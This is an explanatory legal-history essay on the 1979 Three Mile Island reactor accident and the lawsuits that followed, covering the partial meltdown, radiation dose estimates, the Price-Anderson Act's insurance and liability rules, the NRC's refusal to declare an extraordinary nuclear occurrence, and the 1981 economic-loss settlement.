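# Three Mile Island litigation as a precedent for suing over a near-catastrophe

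## The accident, the lawsuits and the legal terms

Three Mile Island is in the Susquehanna River, about fifteen miles downstream from Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. In 1979 it had a nuclear power station with two reactors. On 28 March the newer one, Unit 2 or TMI-2, lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. It was the most serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, although very little radiation reached the public. Thousands of people still sued the plant's owners and operators. Some wanted compensation for lost business or for having to leave home. More than 2,000 blamed the accident for their cancers or other tumours. The last of their cases ended in December 2002.

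The accident was a near-catastrophe, meaning an event that could have caused mass harm but caused much less. Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, so the judges in these cases faced the awkward question of what a court can do about a disaster that people avoided. Courts would face the same question if an AI system nearly caused mass harm but its operators stopped it in time.

### How the core melted

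In a reactor like TMI-2, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to a second circuit of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. At about four in the morning, the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a public summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, attributes this to a mechanical or electrical failure without specifying which. Pressure in the reactor's own water rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. The core still needed water to cool it because radioactive by-products in the fuel keep giving off heat, called decay heat, after the chain reaction stops.

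The relief valve should have closed within moments, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve was no longer receiving the power that opened it, and the operators assumed it had shut. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped through the valve and the reactor's let-down piping, more than a third of the system's capacity. Emergency pumps had started adding water after about two minutes, but the operators didn't know about the leak and had orders never to let the system fill completely, so they shut off most of the flow. If they had left the pumps running or closed the backup valve, the incident would have been only a minor nuisance for the utility.

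*In Re: TMI Litigation* (1999) gives the fullest legal account of the accident. In this very long opinion, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, explained the physics and the course of the accident before ruling on the lawsuits. Within three hours, as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core was above the water, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000 °F (roughly 1,900 to 2,200 °C) or more. The metal tubes around the fuel cracked. Nearly ten hours in, hydrogen exploded inside the reactor building. The staff attributed the pressure spike to a faulty instrument and did not learn until the next day that it had been an explosion.

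The steel reactor vessel and the containment building around it held, but contaminated water ran through piping into an auxiliary building, where the ventilation system blew radioactive gases outside. These were mostly xenon and krypton, noble gases that barely dissolve in water. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, puts the release of noble gases at about 10 million curies. (A curie measures the amount of radioactivity, not the dose anyone receives.) Some radioactive iodine, which worried officials most, also escaped despite the filters.

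On Friday 30 March some NRC officials misread a burst of radiation from the plant and recommended an immediate evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. According to *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a chronology by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, that advice covered about 5,000 people, but more than 140,000 fled. Over the weekend other NRC officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel was about to explode. The plant's staff did not stabilise the reactor until 27 April.

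### How close it came to a large release

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* examined what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong. Some of the hypothetical sequences ended better than the real accident. Several released more iodine, though still too little to endanger the public. In the worst, the fuel would have melted through the bottom of the reactor vessel and dropped onto the containment floor. The commissioners calculated that even then the building and the hard rock under it would very probably have prevented a large escape of radioactivity.

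They hedged this finding heavily. They had not considered further mistakes by the operators during or after the melting, or examined the weak points where pipes, cables and doors pass through the containment walls. They also accepted that somebody else might think of a worse sequence.

Engineers could not see the core in 1979, and they widely believed that the fuel had suffered minimal damage. Rubin and Beckjord (1994), in *Three Mile Island*, a review by two NRC staff members, describe how researchers disproved this over the following decade as they got cameras and cutting tools inside. At least 45 per cent of the core, some 62 tonnes, had melted, and about 19 tonnes of molten material had run down to the bottom of the vessel. Rempe, Farmer and colleagues (2012) give practically the same figures in a later technical review. The first research programme could not quantify how close the vessel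 had come to failing, so eleven countries joined in a second one and cut samples out of the steel. The samples showed that the inner surface had reached 1,075 to 1,100 °C in a hot spot about a metre across, compared with roughly 330 °C in normal operation. Emergency cooling water ended the accident before the steel gave way.

This means the accident came much closer to melting through the vessel than anyone knew when the commissioners were writing. It doesn't overturn the commission's calculation, which already assumed a melted-through vessel.

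Opinion still varies on how close the accident came to catastrophe. Three Mile Island Alert says the plant came within 30 minutes of a full meltdown, but offers no calculation for the figure, and a full meltdown need not have caused a large release if the commission was right about the containment. In *Three Mile Island*, the NRC's own historian, Walker (2004), calls the accident a severe crisis that did not produce a catastrophe. The evidence fits a position between these two. The core was in serious danger of melting through its vessel, but the public was further from a large release than that suggests, though nobody has measured well how much further.

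The commissioners wrote that the accident "had already gone too far to make it tolerable", however much worse it could have been. A regulator can act on that judgement, but a plaintiff with a tumour needed proof of their own radiation dose.

### Units of dose and the official estimates

Dose is the radiation a person receives. American sources measure it in rem and in millirem, which are thousandths of a rem. The international unit is the sievert, equal to 100 rem, so 1 rem is 10 millisieverts. Both units account for the type of radiation, because an alpha particle does far more damage to tissue than a gamma ray of the same energy.

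The NRC puts the dose from a chest X-ray at about 6 millirem and natural background radiation around Harrisburg at about 100 to 125 millirem a year. The Third Circuit used a broader average of 360 millirem a year, which includes man-made sources such as medical X-rays. Radiation visibly injures people, by killing large numbers of cells, only at far higher doses. The court put the chance of such injury at practically zero below about 100 rem, or 100,000 millirem, for gamma rays.

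The official dose estimates for the accident are small on this scale. Government specialists estimated a collective dose of 2,800 to 3,500 person-rem for the more than two million people within fifty miles, the American Nuclear Society reports. The lower figure works out to about 1.4 millirem per person. The American Nuclear Society's *No Radiological Health Effects at TMI* gives an average of about 8 millirem for people within ten miles. The estimated maximum for any individual was under 100 millirem. The plaintiffs disputed these numbers, and the litigation came to depend on whether they had usable evidence of higher doses.

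Even a low dose can still matter legally, because scientists generally assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe threshold. The Kemeny Commission gave an example projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths in the surrounding population, of whom some 325,000 would die of cancer anyway. No statistical method could detect so few extra deaths among so many, and a doctor could not identify them either, because a tumour caused by radiation looks like any other. The health effect the commissioners did find was severe but short-lived mental stress.

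### What a plaintiff has to prove

The injury claims were claims of negligence, the law of carelessness. To win, a plaintiff must prove all four of these things: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by failing to meet the standard of care the law required, the breach caused the plaintiff's harm, and the harm is real damage of a kind for which the law awards money.

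Under the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A small chance of an enormous disaster can therefore put a company in breach of its duty of care even if the disaster doesn't happen. But damage depends on what actually happened to the plaintiff, so people whom a disaster misses have little to show a court, however reckless the defendant was. Much of the difficulty in suing over a near-catastrophe comes from this mismatch between breach and damage.

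In 1995, the Third Circuit made the elements more specific for the Three Mile Island injury cases. Plaintiffs had to prove that the defendants released more radiation than federal rules allowed in 1979, that some of it reached the plaintiffs, that they had injuries, and that radiation caused those injuries.

The injury cases ended without a full trial, through two procedures. The first is a Daubert hearing, named after a 1993 Supreme Court decision, in which a judge decides whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the results. Even a well-qualified expert can fail this test. The second is summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. If a plaintiff has no evidence for one of the four elements, the defendant wins.

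If a court excludes a plaintiff's expert under Daubert, the plaintiff may have no evidence of causation left and so lose the case at summary judgment. This happened to the injury plaintiffs in 1996, after Judge Sylvia Rambo of the federal district court in Harrisburg excluded most of their evidence on radiation dose.

### Who sued, and what became of the claims

The largest group of claimants, residents and businesses within 25 miles of the plant who had lost money, brought more than 15,000 claims. A smaller number of people settled early lawsuits over personal injuries, and the biggest payment went to the family of a child born with Down's syndrome. Most of the more than 2,000 plaintiffs with tumours sued later, in 1985 and 1986. Ten of them went first as test plaintiffs, whom the court calls the Trial Plaintiffs. Another forty-two had sued in Mississippi, which allowed more time to file.

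The defendants were the plant's owners and operators, chiefly General Public Utilities (GPU) and its subsidiary Metropolitan Edison, which ran the station. The companies that built the plant contributed to the early injury settlements. GPU also sued Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, for $500 million, and the NRC for $4 billion, arguing that the regulator's own negligence had contributed to the accident. The suit against the NRC failed. Most of the public's claims fell under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal insurance scheme for nuclear accidents.

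Three Mile Island Alert estimates that by 1989 insurers had paid over $55 million in health, economic and evacuation claims, and that GPU had collected $560 million on its own insurance. Most of the dates in this timeline come from the group's chronology and the Third Circuit.

| Date | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1981 | Economic losses of residents and businesses within 25 miles | Settlement: a $20 million fund, plus $5 million for a public health fund |
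| January 1983 | GPU's suit against Babcock & Wilcox | Settlement out of court |
| April 1983 | Demand that regulators study psychological stress before the undamaged reactor restarted | Supreme Court rejected it |
| 1985 | Early personal injury suits | Owners and builders settled for more than $14 million |
| March 1985 | $110 million in claims for lower property values and lost business revenue | Still unpaid at that date |
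| 1988 | All pending injury suits | Congress created a federal claim, the public liability action, and the suits moved to federal court |
| August 1993 | The forty-two plaintiffs who sued in Mississippi | Dismissal as too late; the Third Circuit agreed in 1996 |
| June 1996 | The ten test plaintiffs and about 2,000 others | Summary judgment for the defendants against all of them |
| November 1999 | Appeals by both groups | The ten lost; the others won their claims back |
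| May 2001 | The remaining injury plaintiffs | Third Circuit barred new theories in support of their medical claims |
| December 2002 | The remaining injury plaintiffs | Their claims ended in failure |

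## How the Price-Anderson Act channelled claims and money

The public received insurance money after Three Mile Island under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, when the commercial nuclear industry barely existed. The Act fixed in advance who would pay for a reactor accident and how much they could owe in total. It mostly left what an injured person had to prove to each state's ordinary law.

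### Why Congress limited liability

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress expected nuclear power to remain a government monopoly. In 1954 it decided to let private companies build and own reactors under federal licences, but the companies hesitated because profits were uncertain and nobody could rule out a disaster, though the industry was confident that none would happen. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1978 that the potential liability far exceeded what the industry and its insurers could absorb. Industry spokesmen told Congress that they would have to withdraw unless it limited their liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a brief for legislators, people generally shared this view from the beginning.

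*Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study by a lawyer for energy contractors, traces government promises of this kind to the early 1940s, when the wartime atomic bomb project agreed to cover its contractors against claims for nuclear accidents.

Under the 1957 Act, each company licensed to run a large reactor had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, then about $60 million. The federal government promised to cover up to $500 million more. Nobody owed the public anything beyond this total of $560 million, however bad the accident. Congress stated two purposes, protecting the public and encouraging the industry. The ceiling helped only the industry, but the guaranteed fund also helped the public, because without it a victim might win a judgment against a company that had already gone bankrupt.

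### The money available in March 1979

Twenty-two years later the ceiling was still $560 million, unadjusted for inflation, but Congress had moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (1979), a notice and background paper issued four months after the accident, describes the layers. Two pools of private insurers would pay the first $140 million. If the damage exceeded that, the pools would charge every owner of a large commercial U.S. reactor a share of the excess, up to $5 million per reactor. The 67 reactors in the system would contribute up to $335 million in total. The government would pay the last $85 million.

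Congress had added the payments by other owners in 1975, which gave every owner a financial stake in accidents at other owners' plants. The payments would also gradually replace the government's share, because each new reactor would add $5 million. Once the industry's own money reached $560 million, the federal layer would disappear and the liability ceiling would begin to rise. The insurers raised their layer to $160 million on 1 May 1979, but the increase did not apply to Three Mile Island.

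All this money was for harm to the public. Brown notes that the Act's definition of liability excludes damage to a licensed plant's own property, so GPU had to seek money for its ruined reactor elsewhere, mainly from its separate property insurance.

### One pool for whoever was liable

Channelling means directing all claims from an accident to one payer or one pool of money, whoever was at fault. The Price-Anderson Act does this by defining those covered to include both the company that signs the indemnity agreement with the government and "any other person who may be liable" to the public for the accident. A firm that designed a pump or serviced a valve therefore has the same protection as the plant's owner, without arranging its own cover.

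The Price-Anderson Act's coverage mattered at Three Mile Island because the plaintiffs sued so many companies and did not need to work out which of them had the money to pay. The defendants in the Third Circuit's 1991 decision *In re TMI Litigation Cases Consolidated II* included Babcock & Wilcox, the engineering firm Burns & Roe and the equipment vendor Dresser Industries. In an earlier appeal, Judge Seitz of the same court observed that the Act covered every defendant before the court.

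International treaties on nuclear liability go further than the Price-Anderson Act. *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an overview by the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 among the main ones. Under these treaties, victims can sue only the operator, an arrangement lawyers call legal channelling, and the operator is liable whether or not it was careless. The American system uses economic channelling, in which a supplier can be legally liable but the operator's cover pays. *Nuclear Liability*, a study of nuclear policy in Southeast Asia by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, uses these terms and adds that American operators accept strict liability (liability without fault) in return for the cap on damages.

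That last point is true only of accidents that the NRC formally classes as extraordinary. For any other accident, the plaintiffs may have to prove that somebody was at fault, and each defendant may argue that another was, even though the same insurers cover them all. Legal channelling would have spared the Three Mile Island plaintiffs that argument, but they could not have sued Babcock & Wilcox or the other suppliers.

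Either kind of channelling weakens the link between being careless and having to pay. Congress has knowingly accepted this, at least for contractors that do nuclear work for the government. Brown records that in 1957, and again before the 1988 amendments, Congress declined to withhold cover in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In 1988 it instead added civil and criminal penalties for those contractors.

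### The challenge to the ceiling

*Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* tested whether Congress could limit the rights of accident victims before an accident happened. An environmental group, a labour organisation and forty people who lived near two planned plants in North and South Carolina sued in 1973. The federal district court held the Act unconstitutional. It found that the Act's ceiling on liability had no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged irresponsibility, and gave the public nothing adequate in exchange. It also found that the Act unfairly put the cost of nuclear power on accident victims when the whole of society benefited. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978, although three of the nine justices did not join the main opinion.

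The plaintiffs had to show that the Act was already injuring them, although no accident had happened. The justices let the case proceed because of the effects of the plants' ordinary operation. Among other things, the plants would heat two lakes that people used for recreation, and the district court had found that Duke Power would probably not finish the plants without the Act's protection. The justices expressly left open whether living in fear of a possible accident would have been enough on its own.

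Chief Justice Burger conceded that any figure for the liability ceiling would be arbitrary, since nobody could know what a disaster would cost. He treated $560 million as a starting point. Experts thought an accident above that level extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised in 1975 to review any such accident and take whatever further action was necessary to protect the public. Burger also rejected the charge that the ceiling encouraged carelessness, because the licensing process was as strict as before and the utility would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. Three Mile Island soon bore out his point about the utility's losses. GPU lost the reactor, and it collected far more on its own property insurance than the public ever received.

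The most important part of Burger's opinion is his argument that the Act gave victims a fair substitute for their ordinary rights, because it guaranteed a fund and, after a substantial accident, removed the need to prove fault. Without the Act, the first people to sue might use up the company's money. William Anders, then chairman of the NRC, had made the same point to Congress in 1975, arguing that what matters to a victim is "collecting a judgment, not filing a lawsuit".

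The Price-Anderson Act caps liability and, in exchange, excuses victims from proving fault after a large enough radioactive release. This is reasonable for a catastrophe, but most of the exchange never takes place in a near-catastrophe, because the damage is too small to reach the cap and the release is too small to excuse victims from proving fault. The insurance that remains is useful mainly to people who can prove their losses.

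### The test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence

An extraordinary nuclear occurrence is an accident that the NRC finds serious enough to excuse claimants from proving negligence. Congress created the category in 1966 as a compromise. Members worried that after a major accident valid claims would be stuck in state courts for years. Some states might require proof of negligence, and in some the deadline for suing could pass before a person knew about a slow-developing illness. But replacing state law with a federal law of nuclear injury met strong resistance. Congress therefore let the regulator require companies to waive certain defences in their insurance and indemnity contracts. The insurers objected that minor accidents would bring many nuisance suits, so Congress limited the waivers to extraordinary occurrences.

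The waivers cover three kinds of defence. The defendants may not dispute their fault or argue that the claimant was partly to blame. They may not rely on the legal immunities of charities or governments. They may not argue that a suit is too late if the claimant sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause, and within twenty years of the accident. State law still applies if it allows more time.

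The NRC decides whether an accident qualifies, and no court can review its decision. The accident must pass two tests, which the NRC's predecessor wrote in 1968. One measures radiation outside the plant and the other measures damage.

The radiation test, Criterion I, is met if anyone off the site received, or could have received, more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or 60 rem to the skin. It is also met if at least 100 square metres of land or other property is heavily contaminated. The dose thresholds were deliberately set well above the limits for normal operation. The official maximum estimate for any individual at Three Mile Island was under 100 millirem, less than one two-hundredth of the whole-body threshold.

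The accident passes the damage test, Criterion II, if any of these things happens:

- Within thirty days, five or more people off the site die or go to hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least fifty people suffer $5,000 or more each, and the total is at least $1 million.

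The cost of an appropriate evacuation counts as damage.

### How the NRC applied it

In July 1979 the NRC began, on its own initiative, to consider whether the accident was extraordinary. Within days, two campaign groups petitioned for a finding that it was, on behalf of five residents of Middletown, the town nearest the plant. A staff panel held a hearing in Harrisburg in November, where seven people spoke, and reported at the end of the year. On 16 April 1980 the commissioners ruled that the accident did not qualify. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island* (1980) gives their reasoning.

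The staff calculated doses for a hypothetical person who was always where the radiation was strongest. They added a generous allowance for measurement error and did not correct for the dosimeters' tendency to read too high. Some totals even assumed that the person was in two places at once. The resulting doses were still only between 1/25 and 1/4 of the thresholds. A separate calculation from radiation measurements put the upper bound for the whole-body dose at about 1.4 rem, or 1/14 of the threshold. The staff thought the highest dose any real person had received was probably about 75 millirem.

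Lawyers for the class-action plaintiffs replied with a hypothetical person of their own, a child at the edge of the site who stayed downwind through all 43 days of iodine releases. They said this child's thyroid dose would reach the threshold. The commissioners rejected this example as unrealistic. That was consistent with their own reliance on an impossible person, because if even an impossible exposure falls short of the threshold, no real person can have reached it, whereas an impossible exposure that passes the threshold proves nothing about real people. Their reasoning did depend on the official estimates of what had escaped from the plant, which the injury plaintiffs later disputed.

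One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, accepted the result but considered the thresholds outdated and too relaxed about radiation.

The commissioners made no finding on damage. They did not need one, because an accident must pass both tests, and they said an explicit finding was almost impossible. The claims before the courts included mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, which nobody could put a figure on without long litigation. The commissioners also doubted whether Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation.

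The accident would probably have met the $5 million test if evacuation and business losses had counted in full, since the class settlement for economic loss alone was four times that amount. The NRC staff conceded in their 1979 background paper that a detailed assessment might reach $5 million, depending on how broadly one read the categories of damage.

The commissioners openly acknowledged that the law fit the accident poorly. Congress had pictured a sudden, large release that injured people and contaminated property, so it assumed that heavy damage would always come with heavy radiation. The accident at Three Mile Island wrecked a reactor and prompted an evacuation but released little radiation, and the law had no category for such a near-catastrophe. The commissioners could imagine an accident with more destruction inside the plant and a wider evacuation that would still fail the radiation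 test.

### The attempt to change the test

In 1985 the NRC proposed three options for new criteria. Two would have lowered the whole-body threshold from 20 rem to 5 rem, and the third would have replaced the two tests with a single list of conditions, any one of which would be enough. The agency received 27 comments, and no option had majority support. In *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, Travers (2000), the NRC's senior staff official, recommended abandoning the proposal and keeping the 1968 criteria. The staff objected that 5 rem was close to what a nuclear worker could legally receive, and that Congress had wanted the waivers to apply only after an exceptional event. They also now thought that the difficulty of estimating damage was less serious than the commissioners had believed in 1980.

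A 5 rem threshold would probably not have changed the result for Three Mile Island, because the upper bound from the measurements was only about 1.4 rem. A law review article, *Abolishing the “Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence” Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, recommends dropping the threshold. That would have made a difference, because claimants could then rely on the waivers after any reactor accident. It would also revive the insurers' complaint about nuisance suits, which the evidence from Three Mile Island doesn't refute, since many people sued with no provable dose.

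### What claimants still had to prove

Once the NRC had refused, the claimants had to prove all four elements of negligence, as in any other negligence suit. The defendants could blame the claimants' own conduct and rely on state filing deadlines. The Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1996) records that the Mississippi plaintiffs lost because they missed Pennsylvania's two-year deadline.

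A finding that the accident was extraordinary would have removed the issue of fault and eased the deadlines, but plaintiffs would still have had to prove injury and causation. For many of the injury plaintiffs, the refusal therefore mattered less than it might seem. In the group of cases that became *Kiick v. Metropolitan Edison* (1986), the defendants had agreed that the court should assume fault when it considered compensation, and the judge scheduled injury and causation for trial first. The defendants evidently thought causation was their stronger ground, and they won on it in 1996. The later plaintiffs did have to prove a breach, and from 1995 they had to prove it under a federal standard of care, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995). But the summary judgment against them rested on dose and causation, which no waiver covers.

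The fund stayed open after the NRC's refusal because the insurers could pay claims under their policies whatever the NRC decided. They had begun compensating evacuated families long before it ruled.

### From federal court to state court and back

The refusal also affected which courts could hear the cases. In the 1966 amendments, Congress had provided for a single federal court to hear all claims from an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, but it made no similar provision for lesser accidents. The federal district court in Harrisburg nevertheless kept the Three Mile Island cases for several years, reasoning that they depended on a federal statute.

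In *Stibitz v. General Public Utilities Corp* (1984), the Third Circuit held that the Price-Anderson Act did not give federal courts jurisdiction over a dispute about electricity bills. Thirty-five customers, all more than 25 miles from the plant, had sued because regulators had let the utilities raise their prices to cover repairs and replacement power. Both sides wanted to stay in federal court, but the judges raised the question of jurisdiction themselves. They applied the rule that a case arises under federal law only if a federal right is an essential part of the plaintiff's own claim. The customers had sued under state contract and tort law. The Act might affect who finally paid or which defences were available, but the customers did not need it to make their case.

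*Kiick* extended this to injury claims. The plaintiffs lived near the plant and alleged emotional distress and chromosome damage, and one attributed a stillbirth to the accident. They had sued before the NRC made its decision, and they argued that a serious allegation of an extraordinary occurrence was enough for federal jurisdiction. Judge Seitz held that jurisdiction required an actual finding by the NRC. The parties also quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Duke Power* that the Act "replaces" state remedies. Seitz answered that the remark concerned the fairness of the liability ceiling, and that Congress had repeatedly said it wanted to interfere with state law as little as possible. The cases went to the state courts, along with others like them.

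Congress reversed this in August 1988. It created the public liability action, a federal claim that anyone suing over a nuclear incident must use. The federal district court where the incident happens can hear these claims, and a defendant or the NRC can have a suit moved there from a state court. Congress applied the rule to suits already pending, including those over the Three Mile Island accident more than nine years earlier. It also raised the liability ceiling for a power plant from about $715 million to roughly $7.3 billion, by Brown's figures.

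Another change concerns near-catastrophes. Before 1988, the Act covered only a nuclear incident, which by definition had to cause injury, illness, or damage to property or its use. According to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the NRC to send to Congress, the amended Act covers legal liability from a nuclear incident "or precautionary evacuation". Evacuees' claims can therefore fall under the Act even if no radiation reaches them, but they must still find a rule of state law that makes somebody liable for their costs.

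The defendants promptly moved the Three Mile Island suits back to federal court. By then these included the claims of about 2,000 people and 72 tourist businesses. This time the plaintiffs wanted to stay in the state courts, and in March 1990 the district court agreed with them. The Constitution lets federal courts hear cases that arise under federal law, but Congress cannot create such a case just by saying that federal courts may hear it. Because the public liability action takes its rules of decision from the law of the state where the accident happened, the district court concluded that Congress had given federal courts jurisdiction without creating any federal law for the suits to arise under.

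The Third Circuit disagreed in July 1991, saying that the Act did much more than choose a court. Federal law limited total liability, spread the cost across the industry, restricted punitive damages and sometimes removed defences. Federal safety rules also determined the duty that a nuclear company owed the public. State law filled in the rest, but only because Congress had adopted it, as Congress had already done for accidents on offshore oil platforms. The court also upheld applying the Act to pending cases. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reported that a second federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, had reached the same conclusion.

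The ruling was harsh for plaintiffs because the court held that no separate state claim survived, so anyone whose public liability action failed had no other way to claim for the release of radiation. It also meant that one federal judge would handle the remaining injury cases together and decide whether their expert evidence met the federal standard. The parties had argued for more than a decade over which court should hear the cases, and no judge had yet ruled on whether the plant caused anyone's cancer.

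### What the insurers paid, and the fund today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the insurers' total payments for Three Mile Island at about $71 million, including litigation costs. That is roughly half of the $140 million in the first layer of insurance, so the owners of other reactors and the federal government paid nothing under the scheme. The NRC does not say how much of that went to litigation.

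The layers have grown a great deal since, and the industry now provides all of the money for large reactors.

| Layer | 1957 | March 1979 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | About $60 million | $140 million | $500 million per site |
| Payments by reactor owners after an accident | None | $335 million | About $15 billion |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | $85 million | None |
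| Total | $560 million | $560 million | More than $16 billion |

After a severe accident anywhere in the country, the owners of the 95 reactors in the pool would now each owe up to about $158 million per reactor. If that ran out, they could owe another 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor, bringing the total above $16 billion. By comparison, the average insurance premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. The NRC also requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, a rule it introduced because of Three Mile Island. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 31 December 2065.

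## Economic losses that were paid, settled or refused

The insurers' first payments went to families who had left home. The American Nuclear Society reports that staff from the insurance pools reached Harrisburg the day after the accident began, opened an office on 31 March and advertised in the local papers. They paid almost $12,000 on the first day and $167,286 on the busiest day, 9 April. In all, they paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 claimants for evacuation costs and just over $92,000 to 636 people for lost wages.

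Only households covered by Governor Thornburgh's advice qualified, meaning those within five miles with a pregnant woman or a preschool child. The insurers paid flat daily rates. An adult staying with relatives received $15 for food and $15 for lodging, and a couple in a motel received $80. Families first got five days' money, then two further payments of three days each. The insurers asked for unspent money back, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that people returned several thousand dollars.

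Recipients did not have to prove negligence to get this money. The Price-Anderson Act encourages such payments by letting insurers help people immediately without admitting liability. If a recipient later wins a judgment, the payment counts towards it, as Rambo (1980) explained in *In re Three Mile Island Litigation* when she decided which claims could go forward together.

The insurers paid nothing to anyone else in the first three months. They turned down 513 evacuation claims from people who seemed to fall outside the governor's advice, though they later accepted several. By 21 June, 65 businesses had also claimed losses, including $150 for a cancelled magic show and $36,148 for a motel's lost trade. The insurers had neither paid nor rejected these claims. The magistrate organising the lawsuits had asked them in May to hold back.

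Most evacuees therefore paid their own expenses. *Statement of Class Action Plaintiffs to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Panel* (Berger and Hovis, 1979), by two of the lawyers suing the plant's owners, used a telephone survey by Cynthia Bullock Flynn to estimate these losses. About 144,000 people within fifteen miles had left home, typically spending around $100. About 34,000 of them missed a total of about 256,000 days of work, and 19,000 lost pay. The evacuees' losses came to $16,000,427, of which insurers had repaid $1,215,000, or less than 8 per cent. People who stayed at home lost another $3 million.

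The insurers paid far less than the losses estimated from the telephone survey, mainly because their definition of who qualified left out nearly everyone who fled without official advice. The estimate was imprecise because it relied on a sample of evacuees, and the lawyers wanted a high figure to help persuade the NRC that the accident had caused more than $5 million of damage, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error or advocacy.

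The survey also recorded why people left. Among evacuees, 91 per cent said the situation seemed dangerous, 83 per cent found the information about it confusing, and 76 per cent wanted to avoid the confusion or danger of a forced evacuation later. Berger and Hovis used these answers to argue that leaving was a reasonable precaution. A harder legal question was whether the plant's owners owed money to people who had left on their own initiative. Because of the 1981 settlement, no court had to answer it for the evacuees.

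### Who was in the class

The first lawsuit reached the federal court in Harrisburg on 9 April 1979, twelve days after the accident began. By late June there were eighteen, and the lawyers combined them into one class action, in which named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a larger group. The 67 named plaintiffs included a car wash, a skating rink, a restaurant and a racing association.

In July 1980 Judge Rambo approved two classes for economic loss, one for businesses and other organisations with property or premises within 25 miles of the damaged reactor, and one for individuals who lived, worked or had property within the same radius. The later settlement also used 25 miles, although some of the first suits had used five or twenty. People who had not evacuated could still be members. Members could claim for lost income, evacuation costs, a fall in the value of their homes, or the cost of testing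 and destroying products that might be contaminated.

The defendants agreed to these two classes. They opposed a third, for people claiming physical or emotional harm, and Rambo certified it only on the issue of medical monitoring. She reasoned that each injury had its own possible causes, so a class action would break up into separate trials. People with economic claims also had to prove the amount of their losses individually, but they shared the main issues of what had gone wrong, who was responsible, and whether those responsible could have foreseen a mass evacuation. Many of these losses were too small to justify a separate lawsuit.

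### The settlement of 1981

After nearly a year of negotiation, the two sides signed an agreement on 17 February 1981. Lawyers for the class mailed 600,000 notices that May, the court held a hearing in August, and Rambo entered final judgment on 9 September. The insurance pools paid $25 million into a fund under the court's control, with $20 million for the two economic classes and $5 million for a Public Health Fund.

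Class members applied to the court-managed fund with claim forms. Three Mile Island Alert counts more than 15,000 claims. If those claims had used up the whole $20 million, the average payment would have been about $1,300. Claims varied widely in size, and one supermarket chain had estimated its losses at more than $300,000.

When Rambo (1982) set the lawyers' fees the following year in *In re Three Mile Island Litigation*, she thought that about 80 per cent of the claims were simple to prove, for example with a family's motel bill or a payslip. The difficult claims came from businesses that blamed the accident for a long decline in trade.

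Tourism losses could be hard to prove. Berger and Hovis told the NRC that the accident might cost Pennsylvania's tourist industry $95 million. They based the figure on a survey of 608 families in six states who were planning holidays, of whom 2 per cent, about a dozen families, said they would avoid Pennsylvania because of Three Mile Island. A petrol shortage and an outbreak of polio among the Amish, whose communities were one of the region's main attractions, may also have kept visitors away in the summer of 1979. A state tourism official's rough estimate was that the accident caused a third of the fall in travel receipts, but an individual hotel would have had to prove how much of its own loss was due to the accident.

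Eleven law firms received about $2.5 million in fees and expenses, roughly a tenth of the settlement. The magistrate had complained in 1980 that perhaps fifty lawyers were working on the case and that too many were reading the same documents. Rambo also found duplication, but she praised the result as good, given the legal obstacles.

### Why the defendants might have settled

The settlement left liability undecided. Rambo thought the defendants would have had trouble denying that their staff or equipment was at fault, because federal and state investigators had already examined the causes in detail. The plaintiffs' weak point was that most had lost only money, and Rambo wrote that their right to recover it had been "doubtful from the time these cases were filed". She raised the basic fees of the plaintiffs' law firms by half, partly because they had risked earning nothing. David Berger's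 firm, which led the negotiations, received double its basic fee.

The plaintiffs' decision to settle is easy to understand. Eighteen months after the agreement, the same judge ruled in another Three Mile Island case that Pennsylvania law did not allow recovery for losses like most of theirs.

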